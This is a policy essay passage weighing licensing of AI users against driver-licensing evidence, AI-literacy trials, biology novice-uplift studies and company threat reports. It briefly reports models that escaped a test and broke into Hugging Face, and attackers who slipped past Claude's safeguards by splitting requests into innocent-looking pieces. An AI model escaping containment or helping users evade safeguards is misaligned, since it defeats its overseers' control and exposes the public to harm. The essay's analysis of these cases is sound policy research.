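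Chiara Farronato and colleagues found no such benefit when they studied an online marketplace for home services, such as plumbing and painting. Customers paid much more attention to prices and reviews than to whether a worker's licence had been verified. In states with stricter licensing rules, customers had fewer workers to choose from and paid more, but they gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. The study isolates the effect of stricter rules reasonably well, but customers may be satisfied with work that has hidden dangers, such as unsafe wiring behind a wall.

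Licensing therefore seems most useful where some practitioners are incompetent, a mistake can kill, and customers cannot tell good work from bad. This supports Friedman's objection to licensing in the case of house painters but weakens it in the case of midwives.

### What transfers to a new technology

Graduated licensing is the most promising model to copy. A new user of AI agents could start with read-only access inside a sandbox, then gain permission to change files, send messages and spend money. This would limit the damage a beginner can do without relying on a course to change habits. But governments set new drivers' limits on night driving and passengers after studying decades of crash records. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so the first limits would be largely guesswork.

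Crash figures are a poor guide to the size of any benefit from licensing AI users, for two reasons. Much of a new driver's risk comes from being a teenager, whereas most people who start using AI at work are adults. Part of the fall in crashes also comes from people driving less or starting later. A threshold for AI could also reduce harm by reducing use, but using AI less would not make anyone more competent, and the people who stayed away would lose the benefits of using it.

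Driver education's disappointing record suggests, though not conclusively, that the five to twelve hours of online study in the LessWrong plan may not achieve much. Teaching should help more where the problem is ignorance. Young drivers mostly know that speeding is dangerous and do it anyway, while many AI users may not know that a model can invent a source. But an AI course, like a driving course, would struggle to change the behaviour of users who know they should check and don't, such as the lawyers who cited invented cases. It could also make users overconfident, as driver education can, if it taught them to get impressive results without showing them how often they miss errors.

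A government would struggle to find out whether a test for AI users reduced harm. Williams and colleagues calculated that, if 20% of new drivers crash in their first year, a trial needs 6,200 people in each group to detect a 10% reduction reliably. Serious harm from an individual's use of AI is probably much rarer. If it affected one user in 1,000 each year, a trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group by the same calculation.

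That would be impossible for a school district, but a company with hundreds of millions of accounts and a record of what its agents do could manage it. The company could require a random selection of new users to pass a short test before running an agent, then compare how often their agents and those of other new users deleted the wrong files or sent private data to strangers. Roberts and Kwan recommended that schools stop offering driver education except as part of a randomised trial. By then, driver education had been common in American schools for half a century, and insurers' discounts and laws were based on it. Tests for AI users have no such history yet, so a trial could still be run before they become established.

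## Can safe use of AI be taught and tested?

A course for AI users is easier to evaluate than a driving course. Researchers can plant mistakes in a chatbot's advice and count how many people accept them, instead of waiting years for crash data. Experiments so far suggest short lessons change how people behave, but not always for the better.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The doctors in one trial had more training than the LessWrong plan would require of any licence holder. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the advice unaltered,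 while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Graders who did not know which advice a doctor had received gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the adjusted gap implies a gap of about 28 points on the cases with errors.

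Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. The result does show that doctors can still make many errors after 20 hours of teaching, which is a poor sign for a licence that depends on five hours.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial, also in Pakistan and also with trained doctors only. Among the 58 doctors who finished it, those who could use a language model scored 71.4% on average, and those who had only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Doctors in the later trial who received partly wrong advice still scored more than 70%, so flawed AI may have been better than none, though the two trials may have used different cases. In the earlier trial, the model by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors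 who were using it, so they must have ignored or overruled some good advice, or never asked for it.

### Lessons for pupils and the public

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether training helps 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. About half, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. All of them then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of those answers were wrong.

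Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. The trial was so small that chance could easily explain this difference. Based on the spread of the scores, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 27 points to a rise of 13. The longer text had a clearer and harmful effect on how pupils judged right answers, as those who had read it rejected 37% of them, compared with 19% in the other group. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

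*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop in a French school. In small groups, pupils aged 13 to 15 predicted whether a prompt would get a useful answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

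Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, while other pupils accepted 67%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at distinguishing the weak replies these prompts produced from good ones. The difference in final answers was smaller, with workshop pupils averaging 11.4 out of 20 and the others 10.3.

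Because the timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, the researchers could not assign pupils at random, and the workshop classes may already have been better at science. The analysis also leaves out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the later session. In addition, noticing that a question is incomplete is easier than noticing that a fluent answer is false. Still, practice probably explains some of the difference between the French and Estonian results. The French pupils spent two hours practising what the researchers later measured, on different subject matter, while the Estonians read a page. Short texts may sometimes work too. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both acceptance of wrong advice and rejection of right advice.

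Training may also help people resist persuasion by AI. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game in which the player acts as a language model in training, guessing the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that earn a reward. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to play it or to watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

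The players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, so if half the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The true reduction in odds could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. The estimate also counts a refusal to give to charity as a success, although two of the three chatbots were doing nothing wrong. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the dubious chatbot than the video group did, which hints at better judgement, but the numbers were small.

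A safe user also needs to know what not to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions without changing their interest in asking lower-risk ones. The Estonian lesson failed to produce this selective caution, though the Australian researchers measured intentions rather than behaviour.

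General warnings are less promising. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

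Safe use has obstacles besides ignorance. In an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people answered questions with a model that the researchers had picked because it was usually wrong. Accuracy was 27% without the AI and 9% with it. Some of the participants who asked the AI would have answered correctly by themselves. Paying people for accuracy presumably made them try harder, but it raised accuracy with the AI only to 16%, so most of the loss remained.

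### The price of suspicion

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting an AI's advice when it is right. Someone who never trusts an AI will score perfectly on a test of overreliance but get little benefit from the AI. How much each mistake affects overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and a user errs in a share *u* of the cases where it is right and a share *o* of the cases where it is wrong, the user's overall accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). As *a* approaches 1, overreliance has less effect on accuracy.

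Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured how often people accept an AI's wrong answers and reject its right ones. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of an online research panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Averaged over the four versions of the task that showed the AI's verdict, tutors were wrong in 70% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 18% of the cases where it was right. For panel members, the figures were 80% and 11%. Overall, the more trusting panel members were right 75% of the time and the tutors 72%, so both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

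With these error rates, the tutors' scepticism would make them more accurate than the panel only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. But that threshold applies only if all mistakes are equally harmful. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the tutors' approach is better when accepting a wrong verdict does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is unlikely for feedback on praise, but quite possible for a drug dose or a command that deletes files. An examiner therefore has to decide what the candidate will use the AI for before choosing a sensible pass mark.

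In real use, people may have more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In the field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students using ChatGPT on quiz problems ignored correct suggestions and got the answer wrong more than three times as often as they followed incorrect ones. The study concludes that students did not rely on the AI too much. A simpler explanation for the difference is that ChatGPT was usually right, so students had few bad suggestions to follow.

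### Knowing about AI or knowing the subject

The case against a single test for every user is stronger if people catch an AI's mistakes mainly because they know the subject. The tutors' lower overreliance is weak evidence for this. Without the AI, tutors judged 70% of the examples correctly and panel members 71%, so the tutors had no measurable advantage at the task. Everyone had also just worked through the same guide to effective praise. The tutors may have rejected more of the AI's advice only because they felt like experts.

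The Estonian puzzles offer slightly better evidence. Pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, then chose their own answer from the four remaining options. They were right only 22 times, or 32%, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. A course on AI can teach pupils to doubt its answers, but they also need mathematics to find the right ones.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge of AI matters too. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the clinicians rated their own familiarity, and following a recommendation is a mistake only if the recommendation is bad. These studies don't show which kind of knowledge matters more. Either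 way, a general test could cover habits such as opening a source before citing it.

### Why users cannot certify themselves

The simplest alternative to a test is to ask people whether they know how to use AI safely, as many studies of AI literacy do. The players in Fan and colleagues' game rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, but the evidence that the game worked comes from what the players did with the chatbots. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of 0.01).

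People who work with AI tend to overrate their results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about three points above the usual standard but overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers normally overrate themselves most, but with AI this pattern flattened or disappeared, and people at every skill level were too confident. Those with more AI literacy overestimated themselves more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

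In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched 18 short videos and tried to tell which ones AI had made. They were right 62% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. On average they overestimated their rank among American adults by 13 percentile points. The bottom quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People who rated their own AI literacy highly did better than others but overrated themselves by more. The study measured everything at about the same time, so it can't show that literacy causes overconfidence. Someone who is generally self-assured would probably claim both high literacy and a high score.

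Self-certification would therefore let through many people who are wrong about their own ability. An exam can measure that error by asking candidates how sure they are of each answer. Examiners can then score each answer by squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A candidate who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while one who is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36. Under this rule, candidates get the best expected score by stating exactly how confident they are.

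An examiner also has to decide whether candidates may use AI during the test. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly a thousand school students practised with AI tutors. Those with a basic chatbot did 48% better than the control group while they had it, and 17% worse once it was gone. Candidates for a licence to use AI should have it during the test, because the licence is about what the person and the machine do together, and a closed-book exam would measure what the person can do alone.

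### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Britain's hazard-perception test for learner drivers, introduced in November 2002, is one of the few licensing tests that researchers have checked against real accidents.

Candidates watch clips from a driver's viewpoint and press a button when they notice a hazard developing, such as the blue lights of an emergency vehicle approaching a narrow bridge. Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when a skilled driver could first predict the danger and closes when the danger is obvious. A press at the start earns five points and a press near the end earns one. The software can disqualify candidates who press constantly.

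Grayson and Sexton (2002), who reported on the test's development, identified four properties that made hazard perception suitable for licensing. Examiners can measure it objectively and reliably, experienced drivers are better at it, people can learn it, and those who are good at it have fewer collisions. On whether people can learn it, *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*, by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, says training lastingly improves how drivers watch the road.

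The fourth property is the hardest to establish, because it usually takes crash records for thousands of drivers. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, compared test results with crash records in Queensland. Drivers who failed were 25% more likely (probably between 6% and 48%) than those who passed to crash while driving in the following year, after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove.

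This connection is real, but it is weak for predicting whether any one person will crash. If 8 in 100 drivers who passed went on to crash, 10 in 100 of those who failed would do so, and the other 90 would not. Such a test can be worth having when failing means more practice and another attempt, but it would be hard to defend as grounds for a permanent ban.

A test can also stop being valid without anybody noticing. In 2015 Britain began replacing the filmed clips in its hazard perception test with computer-generated ones, which look more modern and are easier to update. Nobody checked the new clips until Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) showed 16 of them to 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners for *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*. The experienced drivers scored 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3, as they should if the clips work, but the learners did better on two of the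 18 hazards. Helman and colleagues suspect that in one clip the learners recognised an odd combination of details from their practice material, which would mean that their scores on it reflected revision instead of skill.

Nobody can fail the American test for recreational drone pilots, described in the FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, so it does not separate good pilots from bad ones. The FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST) Test Administrator (TA) Operating Rules* (2022) call the questions a "knowledge check" and state that completing the test does not give anyone an airman's certification.

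Those rules also require the organisations that run the test to delete flyers' personal details after issuing the certificate. They may keep the answers if these are anonymised. This protects privacy, but it prevents researchers from using the records to find out whether people who made mistakes at first later had more accidents. A compulsory quiz of this kind could still teach new AI users something, but the certificate wouldn't be evidence of competence, because everyone gets one.

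The AI experiments described above show that some skills can be measured and that practice can improve some of them. None of the experiments followed people afterwards to see who caused or suffered harm, so a government that used similar exercises as a licensing test would be assuming that the fourth property holds.

### A possible test, item by item

A test of habits might contain the following four items. Each has candidates use an AI, because people can say that chatbots make mistakes and still accept those mistakes.

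| Item | What the candidate does | What earns marks | What will date first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated source | Checks an AI-written page of ten references with a web browser. One reference is invented; another is real but does not support the claim | Opening the sources and finding both faults | The invented reference |
| An unsafe permission | Answers 30 requests from an agent. Two would delete the only copy of a file or send private data to a stranger | Refusing those two and allowing the harmless ones | The look of the requests |
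| Knowing when to stop | Watches a replay of an agent's work as it starts to go wrong, and presses a stop button | Pressing early in a scoring window, and not pressing when all is well | The warning signs |
| Knowing how sure to be | Accepts or rejects 40 answers, some of them wrong, and states a confidence for each | Right decisions and honest confidence | The wrong answers |

The invented reference could be out of date within a year or two, because models that search the web before answering are less likely to make up a source, and software can check whether a source exists. Software has more trouble detecting when an AI misrepresents a real source, so the half of the item that tests for this should stay useful longer. The exam would also be easier than real work because candidates know there is something to find, so the lawyers who filed invented cases could all have passed this item.

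The permission item has the same weakness. Many of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed skim such requests at work, but they would read all 30 in an exam. An AI company could get a more accurate result by adding an occasional harmless test request to a user's ordinary work, with the user's consent, and explaining the mistake at once if the user approved it. The screens may change every few months, but the item will stay relevant until agents stop asking for permission, because users will still have to judge whether an action can be undone and who else it affects.

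Knowing when to stop is the item most like hazard perception, and examiners could score it the same way. The scoring window might open when an agent assigned to fix one program first looks at the files of another, and close when it changes them. Experts would have to agree on when each window opens, which is harder than for a road hazard because an agent may have a good reason for an unusual step. The warning signs will change with each generation of agents, so examiners might need new replays every year, but the skill of comparing what an agent is doing with what it was supposed to do should last much longer.

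The fourth item would go out of date fastest. Puppart and Aru collected ChatGPT's wrong answers in 2024, and several were absurd, such as an object that weighed minus 200 grams and an age for a girl that was not on the puzzle's list. Current models seldom fail so obviously on puzzles for 13-year-olds, so a candidate who learned to look for such errors would be looking for the wrong thing. Videos present the same problem, because each new generator removes some of the flaws that people have learned to spot.

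Better models also make overreliance harder to test. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, 40 typical answers will contain fewer than one mistake on average, and an examiner would need 500 answers to expect ten mistakes. Examiners could instead plant extra errors, as the researchers did in Pakistan. But in a test where half the answers are wrong, as in Estonia, a candidate who distrusts everything will appear to have good judgement. Scoring candidates separately on the right and wrong answers would expose that strategy. The examiner could then weight accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one by how much harm each does.

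AI models would probably change before anyone could check whether scores on such a test predict harm. Helman and colleagues recommend a faster check for hazard clips in driving tests, confirming that experienced drivers outscore learners on each new clip. Examiners could try out AI questions the same way, by adding a few unscored ones to each exam and dropping those on which experienced users do no better than novices. They would first have to decide who counts as experienced. Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that years of use are not an adequate measure. A better comparison group would be people who have repeatedly caught planted errors in their own work without rejecting much that was correct.

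## Does the danger come from unskilled users or from malicious ones?

An exam can show whether someone notices a planted error, but not what they intend to do with the AI afterward. How much this matters depends on where the harm comes from. Users do some harm by mistake and some on purpose, and a model can also fail in ways no user could foresee.

### Three incidents

By the spring of 2026, some companies had left API keys inside software they published, a mistake any programmer might make. An API key works like a password and lets a program use an AI model on the key owner's account.

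A French-speaking hacktivist built a tool to find such keys and spent a month using the keys to attack European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The attacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to escape and break into Hugging Face that summer, and the people in charge knew far more about the models than any licensed user would.

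| Incident | Competence test | Vetting | Product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies published their keys | Could help, since one question would cover it | No help, since the companies were genuine | Could help, for example with keys that work only from agreed internet addresses |
| A hacktivist used the keys | No help, since the attacker knew how to use the tools | Little help, since the attacker used other people's accounts | Some help from refusals and monitoring |
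| Models escaped from a test | Little help, since experts were in charge | No help, since nobody meant harm | Most help, through stronger containment |

Product rules address all three kinds of harm, but none of them completely. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. The incidents also show that one kind of harm can contribute to another. The hacktivist depended on the companies' carelessness, so more competent users would leave attackers less to steal.

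### When the machine supplies the skill

A driving test reduces the danger from unskilled drivers by keeping them off the road, but it does almost nothing to stop a driver who wants to run people over, because that takes very little skill.

A lack of skill among would-be attackers has protected the public from biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Few people want to cause a mass killing, and few of them know how. If 10,000 people wanted to and one in 1,000 of them had the skill, ten could try. If AI raised that share to one in 100, 100 people could try, even though nobody had become more malicious. A test of how well people use AI would not keep them out, and those who passed most easily might be able to get the most dangerous help from it.

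The same effect makes some honest users more dangerous too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) does not treat harmless intent as proof of low risk, because an inexperienced person playing with a coding agent might produce a working computer worm without meaning to. Experts usually learn the dangers of their work along with the techniques, but someone who gets the techniques from an AI may not, which is a better argument for a competence test than malice is.

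The strength of both arguments depends on novice uplift, meaning how much better untrained people do at an expert task with AI than without it. Two studies published in February 2026 measured this uplift in biology and got very different results.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of how much AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block responses about dangerous biology.

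From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily explain the difference.

Some novices did get further with AI. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anything from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

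The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, which an attacker might do.

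### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices across eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each worked under one of those two conditions, usually on a single problem set.

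With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. It was roughly three and a half times as high, which is a very large gain. The study's figure of 4.16 times compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with experts who had no AI on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI did better on three. On one set of virology questions, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not show that a novice with a chatbot is generally as good as a virologist.

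AI made no clear difference in one of the eight sets, where participants received the scientific paper that described the method they needed. Those with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. This suggests that much of the gain in the other sets came from finding the right knowledge, though the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. These were commercial models from mid-2025, and companies have since tightened their biology safeguards.

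### Why the results differ, and what has changed since

A model's answer can be the finished work when the task is done on a computer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also concludes that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

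Hong and colleagues suggest two further reasons why models that do well on written tests helped so little in the laboratory. Experts write those tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, and the models often recommended the wrong materials. The novices may also have used the models badly, since two in five never uploaded a picture. But those who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so lack of use cannot be the whole explanation.

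Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. If poor use of AI is holding novices back, a compulsory course in using it well could make malicious novices more dangerous. The courses that supporters of licensing propose would concentrate on safety, but they would still teach people to check an AI's answers and notice its mistakes, which are the skills the laboratory novices lacked.

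Both studies are already old by the standards of AI. Participants in the laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. *ABC-Bench* (June 2026) reported that every AI agent it tested outperformed the median expert on three tasks that combined biology with programming. One mid-2025 model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly. Such robots could eventually reduce the need for manual skill, which was the main obstacle in the trial.

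Anthropic says its 2025 models were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance about current models, so it has restricted them.

Laboratory evidence has not kept up. Before 2026 it came largely from pilots with eight or ten participants, according to the list of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The AI developer Reflection ran a small novice trial before releasing its Beam model, but the participants only wrote plans and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The finding of no significant uplift therefore applies to the models of 2025 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

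### The people companies catch

AI companies' threat reports describe real misuse, which no trial can reproduce. The reports suggest that technical skill is becoming a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is.

Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The technology magazine ITPro reports that the least skilled attackers used an average of about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20.

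If Anthropic had turned away the least skilled of these users, it would still have kept most of the dangerous ones. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities. But in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes they developed the exploit with AI. Google sees AI both strengthening skilled, state-backed groups and making attacks easier for others. Anthropic goes further and says that state-backed attackers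 now differ from others mainly in intent, because AI gives both much the same abilities.

Fraud depends even less on technical skill with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that had separate departments for finding victims, talking to them and supervising staff. Some workers were careless enough to give their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI found that targeted advertising was key to reaching victims, and that AI-written content alone did not determine whether an operation succeeded.

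Anthropic's five biology cases are the hardest for any test of users to handle. They involved working scientists whose research could have led to vaccines and treatments or made diseases and toxins more dangerous. Anthropic banned the scientists after they evaded its regional restrictions and, in some cases, obscured the purpose of their work, but it does not claim that they meant harm. They would presumably have passed a competence test, and an identity check would have confirmed that they were scientists.

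Vetting individuals might not reveal a weapons programme, even if it detected intent perfectly, because the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. In such a case, a company would have to vet the institution.

Threat reports cover only the people companies catch. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that the most sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. The reports therefore can't show what share of attackers are unskilled, but they do document some people with little skill carrying out attacks that used to need a team.

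### Screening a billion users

Malicious users are also rare, so a test that most of them can pass would mainly exclude honest people. Suppose a billion people use general-purpose AI and one in 100,000, or 10,000 people in total, is malicious. If 95% of honest users and 90% of malicious users pass a competence test, the test excludes about 50 million honest users and only 1,000 malicious ones.

The test stops 1,000 of the 10,000 malicious users. It also excludes about 50 million honest people, or 50,000 for every malicious user it stops. Someone who fails is twice as likely to be malicious as the average user, but the chance is still one in 50,000.

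If *N* people take a test and a share *m* of them are malicious, the test stops *N* × *m* × (1 − *b*) malicious users and excludes *N* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *h*) honest ones, where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest person pass. When *m* is tiny, even a small failure rate among honest users can exclude far more of them than the test stops malicious users.

Letting people retake the test, as LaFollette recommends, solves one problem by making the other worse. If everyone gets three attempts and the results are independent, only about 125,000 honest users fail all three, but so do only ten malicious ones. (In reality, someone who fails once is more likely to fail again, so both numbers would be higher.)

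The table compares these results with other kinds of check. The intent check catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. The small group is a million people who want dangerous capabilities, 5,000 of them malicious. The register turns nobody away, but being on record deters 30% of malicious users and 0.1% of honest ones. All these figures are assumptions.

| Check | Malicious users stopped | Honest users lost | Honest users lost per malicious user stopped |
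|---|---|---|---|
| Competence test for everyone, one attempt | 1,000 | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Competence test for everyone, three attempts | 10 | 125,000 | 12,500 |
| Intent check for everyone | 8,000 | 10 million | 1,250 |
| Competence test for the small group | 500 | 49,750 | 100 |
| Intent check for the small group | 4,000 | 9,950 | 2.5 |
| Register of everyone | 3,000 | 1 million | 330 |

Detecting intent helps a great deal, but most of the improvement comes from checking fewer people. In the small group, one applicant in 200 is malicious, so vetting stops many more malicious applicants for each person it wrongly rejects. Vetting could do worse than these figures if applicants lied convincingly, or better if most malicious people never applied.

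A high ratio of honest users rejected to malicious users stopped isn't always a reason to reject a check. If losing access cost each honest user $100, the single-attempt test for everyone would cost $5 billion, or $5 million for each malicious user it stopped. That would be far too much to stop petty fraud, but cheap if it prevented a thousand deaths. The intent check for the small group would cost only about $25,000 per malicious user stopped, even if each honest professional it rejected lost $10,000.

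The calculation includes only malicious harm. A competence test might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough mistakes, but its supporters would have to show that it did, and many of the 50 million people it excluded would never have hurt anyone.

Checking only the small group also leaves the other 5,000 malicious users with ordinary models, which can do a lot of harm. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or the more restricted Mythos.

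A register could deter those users without excluding anybody, provided they expected it to identify them. Some attackers in 2026 had little reason to expect that. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days and was using new accounts under fresh identities within weeks. A register would have attributed the hacktivist's attacks to the companies whose keys had leaked.

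## Could a threshold be enforced, and whom would it shut out?

American traffic police have long dealt with people who keep driving after the state takes away their licence, and with others who never had one. A car starts for anyone who has the key, so the police rely on number plates, roadside stops and insurance checks to find these drivers. A driver who attracts no attention may not be caught for years.

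### Unlicensed drivers

The AAA Foundation found that 20% of fatal crashes in the United States from 1993 to 1997 involved at least one driver whose licence was invalid, missing or of unknown status, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. A law firm's analysis of federal data for 2017 to 2021, described in Claims Journal's *Study* (2024), found that 24% of drivers in fatal crashes in Texas had no valid licence, compared with 22% in California and less than 6% in New Hampshire. About half of the Texas drivers without a valid licence had no licence at all.

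In Washington State, about 53% of the unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes between 2019 and 2023 had a suspended licence, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2025). Most of them had presumably passed a test at some point, so a harder exam would probably not have kept them off the road. Unlicensed drivers also tend to ignore other rules. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026) reports that 82% of those in fatal crashes had no valid liability insurance. Crashes involving unlicensed drivers killed 808 people in the state from 2020 to 2024.

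Lorry drivers comply with licensing rules much better than car drivers or motorcyclists. In the AAA Foundation's study, 1.2% of those driving combination trucks had a suspended or revoked licence, compared with 6.7% of car drivers and 12.2% of motorcyclists. This is probably because haulage firms check their drivers' licences and have a lot to lose if they don't, while nobody checks private car owners before each trip.

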